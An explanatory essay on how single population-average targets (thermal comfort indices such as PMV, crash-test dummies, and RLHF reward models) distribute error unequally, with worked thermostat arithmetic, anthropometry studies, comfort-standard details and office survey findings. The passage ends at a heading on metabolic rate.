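# Population-average targets in comfort standards, crash tests and AI reward models, and the people they fail

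## What a population-average target is and how it divides error

A population-average target is a single value, body or score that engineers or developers derive from data on many people and then build a product or system to fit. Usually, someone measures or polls a group, reduces the data to one target, and makes that target the default. Building standards, car safety tests and the training of AI language models all follow this process, and in each of them some people are far from the target.

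Many building standards use the predicted mean vote (PMV), an index from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot) that predicts the average thermal sensation of a large group. Engineers choose the air temperature and other conditions to keep the index near zero, and everyone on the floor gets the same air.

In a crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier with a dummy inside and check whether the forces in the dummy stay below fixed limits. The best-known dummy, the Hybrid III, has roughly the size and weight of an average man. A dummy represents a body rather than anyone's preferences, but belts and airbags can still end up tuned to one build.

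In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model that gives each answer one score, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard form of RLHF as training the reward model on everyone's pooled judgments.

A reference person is the body or set of personal characteristics that a standard assumes, such as height, weight, clothing and heat output. A minority here means people far from the target on the dimension that matters, whether or not they form a demographic group and however many of them there are. Women make up about half the staff in many offices. If the reference person is a man, or if most people in the original sample were men, women can still be further from the target than their male colleagues, and that distance hurts them. A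 small group that wants what the target delivers is not harmed in this way.

How much a default matters depends on how easily people can change it. During a winter heating season, researchers changed the default thermostat settings in an OECD office building, where employees had thermostats within reach, and recorded the settings they chose over six weeks. *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* found that lowering the default by 1 °C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average, and that people already in the habit of adjusting their thermostats responded less. In university residence halls, *Nudgeable, to a degree* found that some residents kept the default temperature because they did not believe they could change it, so keeping a default is poor evidence that someone likes it.

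Software users also tend to keep the default. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the share of people using reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free ChatGPT users and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. The programmer Willison (2025) took the low starting figures as a sign that few people had ever used the menu to switch from the older model.

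*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with substantial variation between studies. Such averages are disputed. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges, a category that includes defaults, and found an average of 0.43, but two reanalyses that corrected for unpublished results reduced this to about zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected models also imply a wide spread of effects, in which sizeable positive effects are cancelled out by negative ones that hardly appear in the data. It seems safest to say that defaults often influence what people choose, sometimes strongly, and that no single figure applies to both thermostats and chatbots. The question hardly arises for cars, because passengers can't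 choose the crash-test dummy.

### One room and two temperatures

Suppose an office has one thermostat, and 80 per cent of the people there want 22 °C while 20 per cent want 25 °C. The mean of their preferences is 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 25 = 22.6 °C. At that setting, each person in the majority is 0.6 degrees off and each person in the minority is 2.4 degrees off. Statisticians commonly measure loss by squaring the error, which makes one large error count more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The squared errors here are 0.36 and 5.76, so each person in the minority bears sixteen times the loss of each person in the majority. Since the majority has four times as many people, the minority as a whole bears four times the majority's loss, or 80 per cent of the total.

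The arithmetic works for any split. Let a share *q* of the people want a temperature *d* degrees above everyone else's wish, and set the thermostat *x* degrees above the majority's wish. The average squared loss is

(1 − *q*)*x*² + *q*(*d* − *x*)²

and it is smallest at *x* = *qd*, which is the mean. At that point the majority contributes (1 − *q*)*q*²*d*² and the minority contributes *q*(1 − *q*)²*d*². The two add up to *q*(1 − *q*)*d*², so the minority's portion is exactly 1 − *q*. A minority of 5 per cent bears 95 per cent of the loss, and each of its members bears ((1 − *q*)/*q*)², or 361 times, what a member of the majority does. The gap *d* has dropped out of these ratios, though with half a degree between the groups there is little loss to share. Only an even split comes out even.

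Real groups are less unanimous than this. If wishes within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1 °C, each group's expected squared loss rises by 1, and the ratio between the groups falls from sixteen to about five (6.76 against 1.36). The result describes the part of the loss due to the difference between the groups.

The best setting changes if errors are scored by their size in degrees instead of being squared. Raising the thermostat from 22 °C by a tenth of a degree then adds a tenth of a degree of error for eighty people in every hundred and removes the same amount for the other twenty, so the total error rises. The best setting is now the median, the temperature the middle person wants, which stays at 22 °C for any minority smaller than half. All the error falls on the minority, at 3 degrees each. The table also includes the midpoint between the two preferred temperatures, which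 minimizes the largest error any person has.

| Rule | Setting (°C) | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average squared error | Average plain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 22.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 22.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Midpoint | 23.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.50 |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives forecasters the same rule, that the best single forecast is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. It also shows that the results can be odd when the error measure isn't specified. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the true process and reported its mean each day, while another always said 0.05. The second had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). An engineer who says only that a target "minimises error"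 therefore hasn't said which measure was used, and that choice determines who bears the error.

A small change in group size can also move the median abruptly. A group that shrinks from 51 to 49 per cent of the population goes from having no error to bearing all of it. Preference data can behave in a similar way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, and a model trained on the averaged preferences will optimise for directness.

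A system can get worse over time for the people it serves badly if some of them stop using it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses a case with two equal groups, one at −1 and one at +1, and a target at their mean, 0. Both groups start with the same loss. But if users leave at a rate that rises with their loss, and the developers keep refitting the target to whoever remains, the balance can be unstable. A small surplus on one side pulls the mean towards it, more people on the other side leave, and the target drifts towards the larger group's mean. In a simulated classification task, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy, and after 500 rounds one of them had almost vanished from the data. This loop is mainly a concern for systems that developers retrain on their users' data, since office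 staff, for example, rarely resign because of the temperature.

### When people differ in many ways at once

A thermostat has one dial, but bodies vary in dozens of dimensions. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), a short technical note from the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, is the classic demonstration of how this variation affects an average.

Daniels chose ten measurements useful in designing clothes from the records of 4,063 flying personnel in a 1950 survey. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he fell within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, with the limits rounded to whole centimetres. On most measurements, that band holds about the middle 25 to 30 per cent of the men and is at least as wide as a full clothing size. He then went through the ten measurements in order, dropping every man who fell outside the band. The last column of the table shows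 how many men would remain if the measurements were independent, calculated by multiplying together the shares implied by the first column.

| Measurement | Men near average on it alone | Men left after this step | Men left if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
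| Vertical trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are somewhat correlated, which is why 28 men remained after five steps where unrelated measurements would have left 6, but the correlation was far too weak for anyone to pass every step. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40 per cent of the population.

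The band is arbitrary, as Daniels said, and somebody would have passed with a wider one. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with a band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US military personnel, all men, passed all ten steps, and none of 2,391 civilians did. Women made up about a third of the military sample, but none remained after the sixth measurement. This fits the thermostat arithmetic, since the mean of a mixed sample lies nearer to the larger group.

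Some later accounts of the study differ from what Daniels reported. *Lt Gilbert S Daniels and the Myth of Averages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a study of cockpits in which no pilot came within 15 per cent of the average on the ten most relevant dimensions. But Daniels's band for stature was 4 cm wide in total, while 15 per cent of average stature is 26 cm in either direction, which would include practically every man in the survey. Pettys-Baker and colleagues connect the work with a wave of crashes in badly fitting cockpits, but Daniels does not mention crashes in his note, though he did remark that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result.

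The cockpit problem was real, and an earlier solution was to select pilots by size. *Statistical Concepts in Design* (McConville and Churchill, 1976) recounts that for a time before the Second World War the US Army limited fighter pilots to 68 inches (173 cm) in height. Wartime demand for aircrew ended the size limits, but the aircraft stayed the same, and the paper calls the resulting problems "staggering".

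Designing for a range instead of a point helps less than one might expect. Moroney and Smith (1972), in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*, took 13 measurements relevant to cockpits from 1,547 naval aviation personnel and excluded anyone below the 5th percentile or above the 95th on any of them. (On each measurement, 5 per cent of people fall below the 5th percentile and 5 per cent above the 95th.) This excluded 52.6 per cent of the men, not the 10 per cent a designer might expect, because the men with unusually short arms are mostly different men from those with unusually wide shoulders. Nearly two thirds of those excluded fell outside the range on only one or two measurements.

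A designer also cannot make a 95th-percentile body by combining 95th-percentile parts. McConville and Churchill divided women's height into fourteen vertical segments and added up the 95th-percentile value of each. The sum was 202.2 cm, about 30 cm more than the 95th percentile for stature and 19 cm taller than the tallest of the 1,905 women in the survey. Anyone who makes a "95th-percentile" dummy therefore has to set some dimensions at that level and accept other percentiles for the rest.

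Preferences compound in the same way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that a user in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong on all three. If ten such preferences each split 80/20 and were unrelated, only about 11 per cent of users would be in the majority on every one. Preferences are surely related to some degree, as body measurements are, so the true share would probably be higher, but Daniels's table is a reason not to assume it would be much higher.

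### Five sources of failure

A target can go wrong at several steps as data about people is turned into a default, and fixing one problem may do nothing to fix another. The office thermostat can illustrate each one.

1. The sample contains the wrong people. Suppose the 80/20 poll took place in one building and the company then used 22.6 °C in another, where half the staff want 25 °C. The minority is now as numerous as the majority, yet it bears 94 per cent of the squared error. A poll in the second building would have given 23.5 °C and an equal division.

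2. A wrong input describes the person. Instead of polling anyone, an engineer can calculate a comfortable temperature from clothing and metabolic rate, the heat a body produces per unit of skin area. If the formula is sound and the metabolic rate belongs to somebody else's body, the answer will be right for that other person. Polling more people to refine the formula would not help.

3. The target ignores the spread. An office in which everyone wants 22.6 °C and the 80/20 office have the same mean, and a report that gives only the mean cannot tell them apart. In language-model training the usual preference model goes further and assumes the spread away: *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it treats all annotators as sharing one underlying preference mechanism. A common refinement gives annotators a parameter for how closely their choices follow the shared ranking.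 That allows for careless annotators, but not for careful ones who rank things differently.

4. The counting rule loses information. A show of hands on "warmer or cooler than 22?" would record that 20 per cent want it warmer and would say nothing about the 3 degrees. A choice between two chatbot answers likewise records which one a person preferred and not by how much. Rules for combining votes also differ in what they keep; the Borda count, for instance, ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. No rule is neutral here, since, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes, combining annotations into one reward signal already weights them implicitly.

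5. The options on offer were too alike. Ask the office to choose between 21.5, 22 and 22.5 °C, and the people who want 25 °C will all vote for 22.5. The count then shows a mild wish for slightly warmer air. Annotators who see two answers in the same style are in a similar position, with no way to ask for a third kind. Some of their choices may express no preference at all, a possibility that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) wants developers to check before they argue about how to combine the votes.

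These errors can occur together. If an office standard rests on an unrepresentative sample and also uses the wrong metabolic rate, correcting only one would still leave people too cold.

### Equal errors and unequal harm

A miss of a given size is often worse for some people than for others, or worse in one direction than the other, but the calculations so far treat all such misses as equally bad. Daniels's example was a doorway built to the height of the average man. A man four inches shorter than average and a man four inches taller are equally far from the target, but only the taller one hits his head. The remedy is to build the door for a man of 6 feet 1 inch, which lets 95 per cent of the men in the survey through upright without disadvantaging the short ones. Moroney and Smith mention the opposite case, a control placed as far away as the average man can reach, which the shorter-limbed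 half cannot get to.

Temperature has no free direction of this kind, because warming the room for one person makes it too warm for another. In a crash, someone whose size differs from the dummy's may be perfectly safe in the same car, or the belt may load a part of the skeleton that the test never stressed. An engineer cannot tell which from the size difference in centimetres. Discomfort and a broken rib also do not belong on the same scale. Comparing the three cases therefore means comparing how error is distributed, and the harm in each has to be established from separate evidence.

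### The case for averages

When people sharing a thermostat want two different temperatures, somebody has to be uncomfortable, but setting it to the mean minimizes the total squared error. Moving from the mean of 22.6 °C to the midpoint increases the error by 0.9 degrees for each of four people and reduces it by 0.9 degrees for the fifth. Whether that is a good trade depends on what one thinks a shared setting is for. Hashimoto and colleagues side with the fifth person, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. A company that counts complaints might reasonably side with the four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists average utility, subgroup utility, personal utility and a robust aggregate as candidate goals for language models, and choosing among them requires more than statistics.

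Averaging is appropriate when people are estimating the same thing and differ only by mistake. Ten annotators checking an answer for arithmetic errors will make a few slips, and pooling their votes removes most of them. Averaging causes problems when developers also apply it to questions on which people truly differ. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for a failure to take minority preferences into account where ethics requires it. It also warns against treating annotators' views as noise, or screening out the unusual ones, in a task meant to track what a population wants.

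A single target is also easy to write down and test. Two inspectors with thermometers will agree on whether a room is at 22.6 °C, but they can't check in the same way whether it is comfortable for everyone. Similarly, two laboratories can crash the same model of car with the same model of dummy and compare the readings.

Designing for everyone requires a much wider range of sizes than designing for most people. Using Air Force data from 1967, McConville and Churchill found that the central 90 per cent of men span about 20.4 cm of stature and the whole group about 35.5 cm, so including the last tenth widens the range by about three quarters. They thought it almost impossible to design for more than 90 to 95 per cent of a population without making the clothing, equipment or workplace less effective.

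## How the predicted mean vote turns laboratory votes into an office temperature

P. O. Fanger, a Danish engineer, published the predicted mean vote in 1970, and engineers worldwide still use it. The calculation takes six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, mean radiant temperature (the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces), air speed and humidity. The other two, clothing and metabolic rate, describe the people in it.

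To choose an office temperature, an engineer fills in the other inputs and solves for the temperature at which the predicted vote is zero. This is the mean rule from the thermostat example, applied to votes instead of preferred temperatures. The clothing and metabolic rate often come from a table, since the office may have no staff yet.

### The votes behind the index

The votes came from people in climate chambers, rooms where experimenters can hold the temperature and humidity steady. Each person rated the room as cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) or hot (+3).

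Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink (2021), in *A larger statistical basis and a wider application area of the PMV*, retraced how the PMV was derived from tests on 1,396 people. Nevins and colleagues had tested 720 American college students, 360 men and 360 women, sitting still at temperatures from 18.9 to 27.8 °C. McNall and colleagues had tested 420 more students, also half of them women, at three higher levels of activity. Fanger repeated the sedentary experiments in Denmark with 128 people of college age and 128 elderly people. Fewer than one in ten of the subjects were elderly and the rest were of college age, a narrow base for an index now used to set the temperature for people in their forties and fifties.

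The sample was better balanced by sex. Fanger found that the difference between men's and women's preferred temperatures was statistically insignificant and too small to matter to an engineer, so he combined their votes. Roelofsen and colleagues noticed a possible error. For activity at 1.6 met, Fanger seems to have used the published line for men and left out the line for women. This probably had little effect on office temperatures, because he made his final curve pass through the result for sedentary people, who were far more numerous. The experimenters controlled everyone's clothing and activity, so their result doesn't rule out a difference in offices, where people choose their own clothes.

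### From a heat balance to a vote

A person at a desk produces heat and has to lose it at the same rate. Some of it leaves through breathing, sweating and the diffusion of moisture through the skin. The rest passes through the clothing, then leaves by radiation to the walls and windows and by convection to the air.

Fanger defined the thermal load, *L*, in watts per square metre of skin, as the heat a person produces minus the heat they would lose to the room if their skin temperature and sweating stayed at the levels people find comfortable for that activity. If the load is negative, the person would lose more heat than they produce, so their skin has to cool down to restore the balance. Fanger assumed that the further the body has to depart from its comfortable state, the further the vote will be from neutral.

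The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the method as ISO 7730. In the equations in ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2023), the draft of the current edition, a comfortable skin temperature is 35.7 − 0.028*M* °C and comfortable sweating removes 0.42(*M* − 58.15) watts per square metre, where *M* is the metabolic rate in the same unit and the person does no mechanical work. A second formula converts the load into a vote:

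PMV = [0.303 exp(−0.036*M*) + 0.028] × *L*

The number in square brackets is how far the average vote moves for each watt per square metre of load. Fanger estimated it at four levels of activity and drew a smooth curve through the results. A load of 10 watts per square metre moves the vote by 0.65 of a point at 1 met but by only 0.33 at 2 met, so people are less sensitive to the same imbalance when they are more active.

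The formula always gives a PMV of zero when the load is zero, whatever the number in the brackets. The chamber votes therefore determine how quickly PMV changes as the load moves away from zero, while the neutral temperature depends on the values used for comfortable skin temperature and sweat rate. Roelofsen and colleagues repeated the derivation with data from a later experiment, in which Rohles tested 1,600 students over a wider range of temperatures. The new slope at 1 met is about 23 per cent lower, but the neutral temperature for students in a light uniform stays at about 25.6 °C.

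The original formula's predictions are too extreme in very cold and very hot rooms. At 15.6 °C, Rohles's results give an average vote of −2.81, compared with the formula's −3.49. At 36.7 °C, the formula gives 4.04, although the scale's maximum is 3. Near neutral, the two differ by only about a tenth of a point. ISO advises engineers to use the index only between −2 and +2, which covers any ordinary office, but how well the index fits votes in the chambers doesn't show how well it predicts votes in working offices.

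### The people who remain dissatisfied

Individual votes scatter around the mean, and the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) estimates how many people end up too warm or too cool:

PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

At a PMV of 0 the exponential equals 1 and PPD is 5 per cent. At 0.5 in either direction PPD is 10.2 per cent, at 1 it is 26 per cent and at 2 it is 77 per cent. PPD never falls below 5 per cent, so the model predicts that no single temperature will satisfy everyone. The curve is nearly flat near 0. A PMV of 0.2 raises PPD to only 5.8 per cent, so a small error in the setting barely changes the share of the group that is dissatisfied.

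ISO defines dissatisfaction leniently. It counts people as dissatisfied only if they would vote cool, cold, warm or hot, so someone who finds the office slightly cool every day of the winter counts as satisfied. According to ISO's table of votes, based on experiments with 1,300 people, 60 per cent of a group vote neutral at a PMV of 0 and another 35 per cent vote slightly cool or slightly warm.

PPD also does not show who is dissatisfied. The figure is the same whether a different 5 per cent of people are dissatisfied each day or the same 5 per cent are dissatisfied all winter. The scatter in the votes includes any differences among the people in the chambers, but the calculation centres it on a mean vote for one metabolic rate and one level of clothing. If a whole group of staff produces less heat than the engineer assumed, the mean is wrong for that group, and a larger share of them will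 be dissatisfied than the PPD in the design documents indicates.

### One office at two metabolic rates

Suppose that people in an office wear clothing with an insulation of 1 clo, the usual assumption for winter, that the air moves at 0.1 metres per second with a relative humidity of 50 per cent, and that the walls are as warm as the air. Standards treat typical sedentary work as 1.2 met, and at that metabolic rate the ISO equations give a PMV of 0 at 21.6 °C. If the metabolic rate is 20 per cent lower, at 0.96 met, and the other conditions are the same, the temperature rises to 23.6 °C. The table shows how the body loses heat in each case, in watts per square metre of skin.

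| | 1.2 met | 0.96 met |
|---|---|---|
| Heat produced | 70 | 56 |
| Lost as moisture through the skin | 12 | 12 |
| Lost as sweat | 5 | −1 |
| Lost in the breath | 7 | 5 |
| Lost by radiation and convection | 46 | 40 |
| Comfortable skin temperature (°C) | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| Temperature of the clothing's surface (°C) | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Neutral air temperature (°C) | 21.6 | 23.6 |

At the lower rate, 6 watts per square metre less heat has to pass through the clothing, so a smaller temperature difference is enough. The drop across the clothing shrinks by about 1 degree and the drop from the clothing to the air by about 0.7. The comfortable skin temperature is also 0.4 degrees higher. These changes add up to the shift of 2 degrees.

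The −1 is physically impossible, because sweating can't be negative. It appears because the formula for comfortable sweating falls below zero when the metabolic rate is under 1 met. Replacing the −1 with zero raises the second neutral temperature to 23.9 °C and the shift to 2.3 degrees.

If the building stays at 21.6 °C, a group at 0.96 met has a PMV of about −0.6. The model predicts that 12 per cent of them will be dissatisfied, compared with 5 per cent of a group at 1.2 met. At 20 °C, it predicts about 27 and 7 per cent. A seemingly modest error in the metabolic rate can therefore multiply the number of people who are too cold.

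The chamber votes support the direction of the shift. In the same uniform, sedentary students were close to neutral at 25.6 °C, and students at 1.6 met were close to neutral at 22.2 °C. But these groups differed in activity, while the calculation above is about people who produce less heat doing the same work. Applying the formula to those people assumes that a lower metabolic rate has the same effect whether it comes from sitting still or from having a different body. The calculation also doesn't show that anyone's rate is 20 per cent lower, which only measurements can establish.

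### From the index to a setpoint

European designers can take indoor temperatures from EN 16798-1, a standard on indoor conditions that applies the PMV method to typical buildings. Olesen, an emeritus professor at the Technical University of Denmark, gives the standard's temperature ranges for sedentary work, at a metabolic rate of 1.2 met. The ranges are for operative temperature, which combines air and surrounding surface temperatures.

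| Category (level of expectation) | PMV | PPD | Winter, 1 clo (°C) | Summer, 0.5 clo (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (high) | −0.2 to +0.2 | under 6% | 21–23 | 23.5–25.5 |
| II (medium) | −0.5 to +0.5 | under 10% | 20–24 | 23–26 |
| III (moderate) | −0.7 to +0.7 | under 15% | 19–25 | 22–27 |
| IV (low) | −1.0 to +1.0 | under 25% | 17–25 | 21–28 |

The designer first picks a category, normally II. The heating system must then be able to maintain the bottom of that category's winter range, 20 °C for Category II, and the cooling system must be able to maintain the top of its summer range, 26 °C. When the building is in use, the temperature may drift anywhere within the range, and the building's operator chooses a setpoint there. According to Olesen, in *Indoor Environmental Quality*, guidance on the European Union's law on the energy performance of buildings recommends Category II for new buildings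 and lets member states use Category III for existing ones.

The standard suggests a higher category for people with special needs, such as children, elderly people and people with disabilities, but this may help them less than it seems to. All four winter ranges in the table assume 1.2 met, so moving from Category II to Category I mostly narrows the range around the same centre. The neutral temperature calculated for people at 0.96 met is 23.6 °C, which is inside the Category II range but outside the Category I range. Category I protects them from a room at 20 °C, but it also excludes the temperature that would suit them best unless the designer changes the metabolic rate.

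### What ASHRAE 55 and ISO 7730 require

The main American standard is *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023), published by ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, and usually known as Standard 55. Its stated purpose is to produce satisfactory conditions for "a majority of the occupants". It contains methods for finding acceptable conditions at a given metabolic rate and clothing level, and requirements for demonstrating that a design meets them. It does not prescribe a setpoint, citing differences in metabolic rate and clothing between occupants.

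The designer can therefore enter a metabolic rate that suits the actual staff, but one who enters 1.2 met for everybody can comply with the standard and still set the wrong temperature for some of them. The program in ASHRAE's appendix calculates only PMV, whereas ISO's calculates both PMV and PPD, so an engineer who relies on ASHRAE's program alone gets an average vote without an estimate of how many people would be dissatisfied.

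Compliance with the standard is voluntary unless a government requires it. The 2023 edition was still current in August 2026, when an addendum, ASHRAE's *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2026), added an optional survey question on how sensitive people think they are to heat and cold.

ISO 7730 sets the formulas but leaves much of the decision to others. Its example comfort categories and table of metabolic rates are in annexes marked "informative", meaning they are guidance, not requirements. ISO says the method applies to healthy men and women.

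ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), published in September, contains less about differences between people than the edition it replaced. Its foreword lists the deletion of text on long-term evaluations, adaptation and diversity first among the main changes, without giving a reason. According to the 2023 draft, these parts had moved to a separate technical guideline, but tracked changes in ISO's final draft show that the editors cut this explanation to the word "deletion".

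The change therefore looks like a reorganisation and probably not a judgement that diversity is unimportant. The new edition's introduction still describes ethnic, national and geographical differences as important, especially in spaces without heating or cooling systems. It refers readers to a technical report, ISO/TR 23663, for guidance on these differences, and to another standard, ISO 28803, for people with special requirements such as physical disabilities. The table of contents of the previous edition, ISO (2005), shows that the clause on adaptation took up no more than a page, so the loss on that topic may also have been small.

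But ISO removed the text before the replacement was ready. In June 2026, nine months after the new edition came out, ISO still listed ISO/TR 23663 as a committee draft. An engineer who bought ISO 7730 in that period got the formulas and a reference to guidance that ISO had not yet published.

### The adaptive model

The main rival to PMV, the adaptive comfort model, is based on the idea that people adjust to their surroundings. They change their clothes, open windows and switch on fans, and their bodies and expectations shift with the seasons. An adaptive model relates the indoor temperatures people find acceptable to the weather outside. Researchers derived the models in the standards from field studies in offices, where people worked at their own desks in their own clothes.

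The European version uses a running mean of outdoor temperature over the past week, in which recent days count for more. In the approximate formula that Olesen gives, yesterday has a weight of 1 and the six days before it have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the designer divides the weighted sum by 3.8. After six days at 18 °C and one at 28 °C, for example, the running mean is 20.6 °C. The designer uses the running mean to find the range of acceptable indoor temperatures, which is higher when the running mean is higher. The designer does not have to estimate anyone's clothing, because the relationship already reflects how people dress for the weather.

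This avoids having to guess how people will dress, which is one of PMV's weaknesses, but the model applies to far fewer buildings. ASHRAE 55 allows it only in spaces where the occupants control the conditions themselves and no mechanical heating or cooling is running. Typical occupants must have metabolic rates between 1.0 and 1.5 met and be free to vary their clothing at least between 0.5 and 1.0 clo, and the prevailing mean outdoor temperature must be between 10 and 33.5 °C. A sealed, air-conditioned office does not qualify, and Olesen adds that an open-plan office may not either, because people in the middle of the room can't easily reach a window.

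The two approaches can also be combined. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2026), a technical report on adaptive methods, covers the regression models and two hybrids, an adaptive version of PMV and an adaptive heat-balance model. Any of these can adjust the target for the season or climate, but two colleagues in the same room still get the same target. If one is always colder than the other, the designer can't tell which one from the weather outside.

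## Who is uncomfortable in offices, and why

Researchers can check the predicted mean vote (PMV) in an occupied office against the occupants' actual votes. They measure the conditions near someone's desk, estimate that person's clothing and metabolic rate, calculate PMV, and ask the person to vote on the same seven-point scale. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) used a global database that combines more than 50 field studies and had 56,771 records with both a PMV and a vote.

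PMV predicted the correct category, out of seven, for 34 per cent of the votes. Its average error was 1.02 points, and it explained 8 per cent of the variance. About 41 per cent of the votes were "neutral", so always guessing neutral would have been more accurate. Cheung and colleagues also fitted a model that uses only air temperature and predicts neutral for anything from 18 to 30 °C. Its 43 per cent accuracy barely beats the constant guess, though they present it as evidence that a simple model can beat PMV.

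### An index for groups, tested on individuals

Even an index that predicted the average vote perfectly would often be wrong about individuals. In ISO's table, only 60 per cent of people vote neutral at a PMV of 0, so the highest score such an index could get in a neutral room is roughly 60 per cent. PMV reached 43 per cent.

The share of variance the index can explain also has a ceiling below 100 per cent, because people in the same room vote differently. Suppose the index predicted the mean vote in every room exactly, the room means had a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual votes scattered around them with a standard deviation of 1. The index would then explain only 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent, of the variance in individual votes, though 8 per cent is still poor by comparison.

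For a fairer test, Cheung and colleagues grouped the records by predicted category and calculated the mean vote in each. The best-fitting line was 0.41 × PMV + 0.16; a perfect index would have a slope of 1. A prediction of +2 went with an average vote of about +1, and a prediction of −2 with about −0.7.

| Records | Individual votes predicted correctly | Slope for group means | Average error of group means |
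|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Air-conditioned buildings | 35% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Naturally ventilated buildings | 34% | 0.37 | 1.11 |
| Offices | 34% | 0.37 | 1.12 |

Most of the error of 1.06 comes from extreme conditions, though it looks no better than the result for individuals. On the fitted line, the error is about 0.2 when PMV predicts neutral and 1.9 when it predicts cold. Offices are seldom near cold on this scale. Each "group" also pools people from many buildings and countries, so the test doesn't show how well PMV predicts the mean vote in a particular office.

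Some of the flattening may come from random errors in the clothing and metabolic rate data, which would lower the slope even if the formula were right. Cheung and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from faults in the formula. They reasonably add that a formula has a practical problem if trained researchers can't measure its inputs well enough in real buildings.

When PMV predicted neutral, people rated the temperature unacceptable in about 25 per cent of votes, whereas PPD would be 5 per cent. (The two measures differ somewhat, since PPD infers dissatisfaction from the thermal vote.) When PMV predicted cool or cold, people rated the temperature acceptable in nearly 75 per cent of votes. The dissatisfaction curve worked much better near neutral when applied to people's actual votes, so most of the error lies in predicting the vote. An office can therefore meet its target and still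 leave perhaps a quarter of the staff unhappy with the temperature.

### Cold offices in the United States

The best large source on who is uncomfortable in offices is a web survey run by the Center for the Built Environment at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 responses from 435 US office buildings, collected between 2000 and 2019. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, while comfort standards allow 20 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the dissatisfied respondents were women.

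Parkinson and colleagues report that women were 1.8 times more likely than men to be dissatisfied with office temperatures. This is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of percentages when dissatisfaction is common. If 55 per cent of respondents were women, which would fit their share of the complaints, then about 44 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men were dissatisfied, a ratio of 1.4. On these figures, dissatisfaction among men is also well over the 20 per cent limit.

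Dissatisfied people in the survey were more likely to be too cold than too hot, even in summer, and most gave the same answer for summer and winter. Men accounted for only 24 per cent of the complaints about cold in summer. Both sexes most often blamed a lack of control over the temperature. A third of the dissatisfied men thought there was too little air movement, while a third of the women thought there was too much. Women were also more likely to say that the temperature interfered with their work (42 per cent, against 29 per cent of men).

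The buildings are not a random sample. Nearly half the surveys came from California, and people chose whether to respond. To get evidence from elsewhere, Parkinson and colleagues collected 16,791 geolocated tweets from 2010 to 2019 that contained "cold" or "freezing" together with "office", "desk" or "building". They could guess the user's sex from the name for 11,247 of the tweets. Women wrote 66 per cent of these, although they make up an estimated 55 per cent of US Twitter users. Women's tweets about cold offices increased in summer, while men's increased only in winter.

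The researchers checked 100 of the tweets by hand. Eighty-five were about a cold office, and 93 of the guesses about the writer's sex looked correct. But the search terms covered only cold, so the tweets can't show whether overheated offices are just as common. Women may also write about being cold more readily than men do. The seasonal pattern is harder to explain that way, because a general habit of complaining should not become stronger in July.

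Neither source measured room temperatures. REHVA, a European federation of heating and ventilation associations, cites a 2009 study of 100 office buildings where the average was about 22.9 °C in summer and 23.4 °C in winter. The buildings were therefore slightly cooler in summer, when people wear less. The summer average is just below the 23–26 °C that the European standard gives for Category II, while the winter average is near the top of the winter range.

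### The argument about metabolic rate

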